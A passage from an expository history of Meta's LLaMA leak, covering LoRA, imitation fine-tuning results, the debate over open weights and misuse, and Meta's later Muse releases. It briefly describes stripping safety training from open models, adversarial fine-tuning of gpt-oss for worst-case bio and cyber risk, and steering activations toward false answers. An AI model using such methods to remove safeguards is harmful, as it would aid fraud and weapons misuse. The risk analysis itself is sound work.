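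Much of his case depended on a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning cheaper. A language model stores its weights in large grids. In the 7B LLaMA, many of these are 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every one of them. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and learns two thin strips, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is a full-sized grid of changes. Together the strips contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full grid, so training needs much less memory. The programmer Eric Wang used LoRA to repeat the Alpaca training within hours on one gaming graphics card.

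People could share these small updates and add one on top of another, so Sernau expected the improvements to accumulate. He thought many quick changes to small models would eventually beat the slow work of training large ones from scratch.

He wrote quickly and got some dates wrong. He dated llama.cpp to 18 March, after the Raspberry Pi experiment that had used it, and Vicuna to 19 March, eleven days before its announcement. These errors don't weaken his argument much. A bigger weakness is that his evidence of quality came largely from tests like Vicuna's, although he called Vicuna's "suspect". Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo when they published it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also disagreed with it, though he told The Verge that he hadn't read it in detail.

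That same month a Berkeley group tested the central claim. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitations of ChatGPT and measured what the models had learned. Seven of the paper's eight authors had built Koala.

For the 2023 paper "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", researchers collected ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, public Discord channels and an existing research dataset. They fine-tuned the 7B and 13B LLaMA models and the older, smaller GPT-2 to imitate ChatGPT, using different amounts of this material, from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

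However, training on the broad collection of conversations didn't improve the models' scores on any of the benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and it made some scores worse. The clearest figures are for Natural Questions, a test of facts found on Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
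| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT, but imitating it broadly made the same model worse. Gudibande and colleagues think broad imitation failed because ChatGPT had learned far more from its original training than LLaMA had, and a small amount of fine-tuning couldn't make up the difference. Their largest fine-tuning dataset was less than a six-thousandth the size of the trillion tokens used in the 13B model's original training. Using a larger base model steadily improved the scores.

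The raters liked the imitations because the models had learned to copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitation answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but got the content completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. GPT-4's ratings followed much the same pattern as the humans', which is another reason to distrust Vicuna's percentage.

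The two kinds of test disagree partly because they asked about different things. Gudibande and colleagues had removed programming questions from the prompts because ordinary raters couldn't judge them. They also acknowledged that ChatGPT might have seen some of the benchmark questions in training, which would exaggerate the gap. The result applies to fine-tuning on copied conversations, not to all fine-tuning, since Meta's own brief instruction tuning had raised the 65B model's MMLU score.

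Imitation did transfer some useful behaviour. The models became less toxic as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline some requests as it did. This suggests that a group with a good base model can skip much of the expensive work of writing examples by hand. Sernau was right that outsiders could now do this part cheaply. But he had called retraining from scratch "the hard path" and advised Google to put more effort into small models, whereas the Berkeley results suggested that better open models would come from better base models, which somebody still had to pay for.

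Later work has made imitating a stronger model look more effective than it did in 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported fine-tuning smaller models, including two of Meta's later Llamas, on about 800,000 examples from its much larger R1 model, most of them problems with the reasoning written out. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead.

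This is a real gain in skill, and the phrase "false promise" now sounds too sweeping, but the result doesn't contradict the Berkeley experiment. DeepSeek started from much better base models than the first LLaMA and concentrated on a few subjects, mainly mathematics and programming, much as the 6,000 targeted questions had concentrated on trivia. The examples also contained the steps of a solution, which a model can learn to reproduce on new problems, whereas training on confident answers about unfamiliar facts mostly makes a model sound confident. The method also required someone to build R1 first.

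## Was the release a mistake? The main views and the evidence

By June 2023 a hobbyist could run LLaMA on a good laptop and retrain it for about $100. Critics and defenders of the release agreed on this, but not on whether Meta should have foreseen it or whether it did any harm.

### The case against the release

Within days of the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish said that "open sourcing these models was a terrible idea" and warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", in remarks quoted by The Verge. Personalization matters because filters can catch identical emails sent to a million people, but a language model can write each victim a different message for almost nothing, using whatever the fraudster knows about them.

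Senators Blumenthal and Hawley made the longest case against the release in their letter of 6 June 2023 for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given its minimal protections. They also stressed that nobody could undo the spread, whereas OpenAI could still respond when people abused ChatGPT.

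The senators also thought Meta had hardly considered the danger before the release. Meta's published tests support this view, and earlier warnings from its own legal and policy staff show that the risk was apparent at the time.

The senators gave the example of a note in which someone pretends to be the recipient's son and asks for money to get out of trouble. ChatGPT refused to write it, but LLaMA complied, which is unsurprising because Meta hadn't trained it to refuse anything. A competent swindler can write one such note in two minutes, so the example is more worrying if someone uses the model to write ten thousand, each with the right names in it.

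The senators accepted in their letter that open models let outsiders find flaws a company misses, and that a few large firms might dominate AI without them. But they thought that, at least for the time being, a company could deal with abuse better if it kept its model on its own servers.

### The case for wider access

Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who had checked the leaked files, thought open systems were good on balance because they kept OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only suppliers of complex models. Shawn Presser, who had helped spread the weights, was more interested in what people could do with their own copy. He imagined a model that ran on a home computer, was trained on the owner's emails and could answer questions about their schedule and old ideas.

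Mark Zuckerberg developed the argument about concentration further in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*). He said that someone who knew about next year's software flaws today could break into almost any system. A very capable AI might give its owner that advantage, so he worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI than about everyone having a good one. He argued that if hospitals and banks have strong AI too, they can find and fix their own flaws. Patel asked whether this would work for biological weapons, where a defender can't simply install an update. Zuckerberg replied that he wasn't sure everything worked like software security, and that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk.

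Vipul Ved Prakash answered the senators. He ran Together, the company behind the RedPajama copy of LLaMA's training data, so he had a commercial interest in open models, but he had also helped create a widely used anti-spam system. He told VentureBeat that spammers wouldn't bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to produce messages. He compared language models to programming languages, which nobody proposes to restrict even though people also use them to write malicious software. He feared that limiting access would hand the technology to a few companies that had shaped the debate about its dangers.

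After the leak, Meta told Vice that its way of releasing the model balanced responsibility and openness. Stella Biderman objected to the leak even though her group, EleutherAI, publishes its own models. She told The Verge that ignoring a company's good-faith attempt to share its work would "make it harder for people to release things".

### Was the application form a safeguard?

Meta said it approved applicants case by case. The senators called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", which is a reasonable description of what happened after approval but unfair as a description of the application process. Meta checked people before they downloaded the weights but couldn't control what they did with them afterwards, so the weights would stay private only if no approved applicant shared them.

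The more people receive the files, the less likely it is that none of them will leak them. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, independently of the others. With 4,000 recipients, the number The New York Times reported, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. If each recipient's chance is only one in ten thousand, the chance of at least one leak is still about 33%. The individual probabilities are invented, and Meta may not have approved all 4,000 people by the time of the leak, but the calculation shows why vetting would have had to be extraordinarily good to prevent one.

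Meta's earlier experience with OPT-175B may have misled it. A LessWrong post, *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, pointed out that OPT-175B hadn't leaked, although Meta had also given it out on request. If each of that model's first 668 recipients had a one in a thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak was about 49%, so the absence of a leak wasn't much evidence that giving models out on request worked. People also had less reason to leak OPT-175B, which was weaker than LLaMA and far too large to run at home.

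Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, that the result "felt a bit like Swiss cheese." The licence probably did more than the access form to restrain people, at least those at companies with lawyers. The company Together would have had little reason to rebuild the training data from scratch if businesses had felt free to use the leaked weights.

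The senators asked Meta about its vetting and what it had done to prevent a leak, and wanted answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, though at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API (a connection to a program on the company's servers) or in a restricted environment that Meta controlled. Either alternative would have let Meta keep the weights private, barring a break-in. Whether either would have been better than sharing the weights depends on how much harm the weights did and what researchers could do only by having them.

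### Did harm follow?

In the week of the leak, Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. This was a useful check on the predictions, but it wasn't evidence about LLaMA, whose weights had leaked only a few days earlier. Their definition of malicious use was also narrow. As The Verge explained, they didn't count AI-written spam on websites, because the people behind it weren't trying to cause harm, though someone worried about spam in general would have counted it.

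Their main argument, which didn't depend on the count, was that disinformation already cost so little to write that making it cheaper wouldn't change much. A propagandist still needs accounts, an audience and readers who believe the message, and a language model doesn't provide those. They saw more danger in models that could hold a personalized conversation with a target, which can be much more persuasive than a single message. Ladish had a similar concern but expected trouble sooner.

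This is an argument about marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. If fraudsters would steal $100 million with other tools and $101 million with LLaMA as well, the marginal harm is $1 million, even if they used LLaMA for half the thefts. Counting crimes that involved a model therefore exaggerates its effect. But a count that includes only the crimes people notice can understate the harm, which is a serious problem for a model that runs on private machines. OpenAI can search its records for abuse, but nobody has such records for LLaMA, and a phishing email doesn't show which program wrote it. The Decoder asked at the time whether anyone would be able to detect the misuse.

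Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk. He argued that it was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model that was already public. But size is a poor measure of the difference between the two, since the largest LLaMA scored nearly twice as high as GPT-NeoX on the MMLU exam. The senators were right that LLaMA was a large step up from what the public could download.

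Manning's better argument was that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates had just made Falcon available, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better than LLaMA. He therefore thought Meta's release would make little difference to the spread of the technology. By that reasoning, the leak gave people a model of this quality about three months early. This is uncertain, since other developers may have published partly because LLaMA had been so popular, but a stricter release would probably have caused a delay of a few months at most.

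The documented uses of LLaMA that critics could point to in 2023 were minor. The senators cited Stanford's withdrawn Alpaca demonstration and people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app. The New York Times reported that Stanford researchers had shown the system could easily produce racist material, though this demonstrated a capability rather than actual misuse. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a large spam or phishing campaign to the first LLaMA.

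In a more serious case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early Llama. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. That is only about twice as many examples as Stanford used for Alpaca. Meta said that military use broke its terms, but RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, observed that such a ban is hard to enforce.

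It isn't clear that the first LLaMA was involved. One copy of the Reuters report names the model as Llama 13B, while the version in The Japan Times (2024) names Llama 2 13B, and both generations had a model of that size. If it was Llama 2, the researchers used a model Meta had published on purpose, and neither the leak nor the application form played any part. Either way, the report describes a research paper, not a system in service. By 2024 Chinese companies were also publishing capable models, so the army probably gained little extra from using Meta's. According to Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep China out, because its scientists work so closely with American ones.

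Later developers have tried to measure marginal risk before a release. In August 2025 OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which describes how it fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, but it might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models. Meta did not run this kind of test in 2023. The test is useful because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. But OpenAI was judging its own product, didn't test for ordinary fraud, and didn't measure how much crime the model would actually lead to.

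Reasoning from marginal risk also has a weakness when companies use it repeatedly. Each developer can compare its model with the last one published and find the difference small, but after ten such releases the public has a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who now funds AI safety work, held a similar view. He told Goldman that he didn't oppose open models but thought it wrong "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". The modest record of harm from the first LLaMA is therefore some evidence that releasing it was tolerable, but very little evidence about the much stronger models available for download now.

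### Did safety research gain?

Meta said it shared LLaMA because researchers needed it to study why models produce falsehoods and abuse. One example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard used LLaMA to investigate whether a model that gives a false answer still has some internal record that the answer is false.

The 7B LLaMA has 1,024 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Li's team had the model read true and false answers to questions and recorded the output of every head. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from that output whether the answer was true. The classifiers worked well for some heads, and each also gave a direction in which the head's output tended to differ between true and false answers. While the model was writing an answer, the team pushed the output of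 a few dozen of the heads with the most accurate classifiers in the "true" direction at each token, without changing any of the model's weights.

With only a few hundred examples, the method raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, the set of trick questions Meta had also used. Applying it too strongly made the answers less helpful, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. The questions mostly concern popular misconceptions, so the result doesn't show that the method would prevent other kinds of error, but it was still a substantial finding about how the model works.

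The team couldn't have done this through an ordinary API, which returns only text, because they had to read and change the model's internal activity thousands of times. The restricted environment the senators suggested might have worked if Meta had built tools for this, but researchers would have had to ask Meta for each new kind of experiment.

They did not need the leak, though. The application form was meant for applicants like a Harvard laboratory and most other academic groups. The leak mainly helped people who had no institution or didn't care about the licence. *Runaway LLaMA* called it ironic that bad actors would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers held back. The safety benefits are therefore a better argument for releasing weights to researchers than for releasing them to everyone. The same access that lets someone push a model toward true answers also lets them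 push it toward false ones.

### Meta's releases after LLaMA

The most direct account of how the leak affected Meta comes from LeCun, who told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by how many people wanted the leaked model. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, saying "You have to open-source that stuff." The leaders argued about it in weekly calls until Zuckerberg decided. A week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat passed on a report that Meta was preparing a commercial version, so the letter evidently hadn't deterred the company. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use, but restricted its use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

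LeCun had wanted Meta to work openly since he joined in 2013, and he told this story in late 2024, when Llama looked like a triumph. Meta also had reasons unrelated to the leak, since it was behind OpenAI and hoped outside developers would help it catch up. The 100,000 applications for LLaMA would have revealed much of the demand anyway. The leak probably made the decision easier and faster, because it showed what people would build and because Meta could no longer argue that an application form kept the weights private. Biderman's fear that companies would share less didn't come true at Meta, although Meta did give up the arrangement that relied on trusting researchers.

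Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's research laboratory, told The Verge (2023) in October that being open "drives us not to release anything that isn't very safe". If she was right, restricting access to LLaMA may itself have done some harm, by letting Meta test the model as if only researchers would use it. Zuckerberg told Patel in 2024 that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model became capable of something it couldn't responsibly release. He also agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to strip out a model's safety training.

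Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, with an essay in which Zuckerberg again warned about a few companies or governments controlling AI. He also presented open models as a way to compete with Chinese developers, according to Fortune (2026).

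The larger release came on 15 October 2026, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open without requiring an application form. The model has 816 billion parameters, more than twelve times as many as the largest LLaMA. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, the licence for Muse Spark Open requires a separate agreement from companies that use the model and earn more than $20 million a month, and it binds users to a list of acceptable uses. Lambert expected many people to ignore the licence.

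Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people would run it without the filters that companies use on their own servers. Lambert estimated that this lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) also reports that Meta tested the model for the most severe risks and that the model met the thresholds for release. This is far more than Meta did for the first LLaMA, but Meta set the thresholds itself and published the weights before the full evaluation report.
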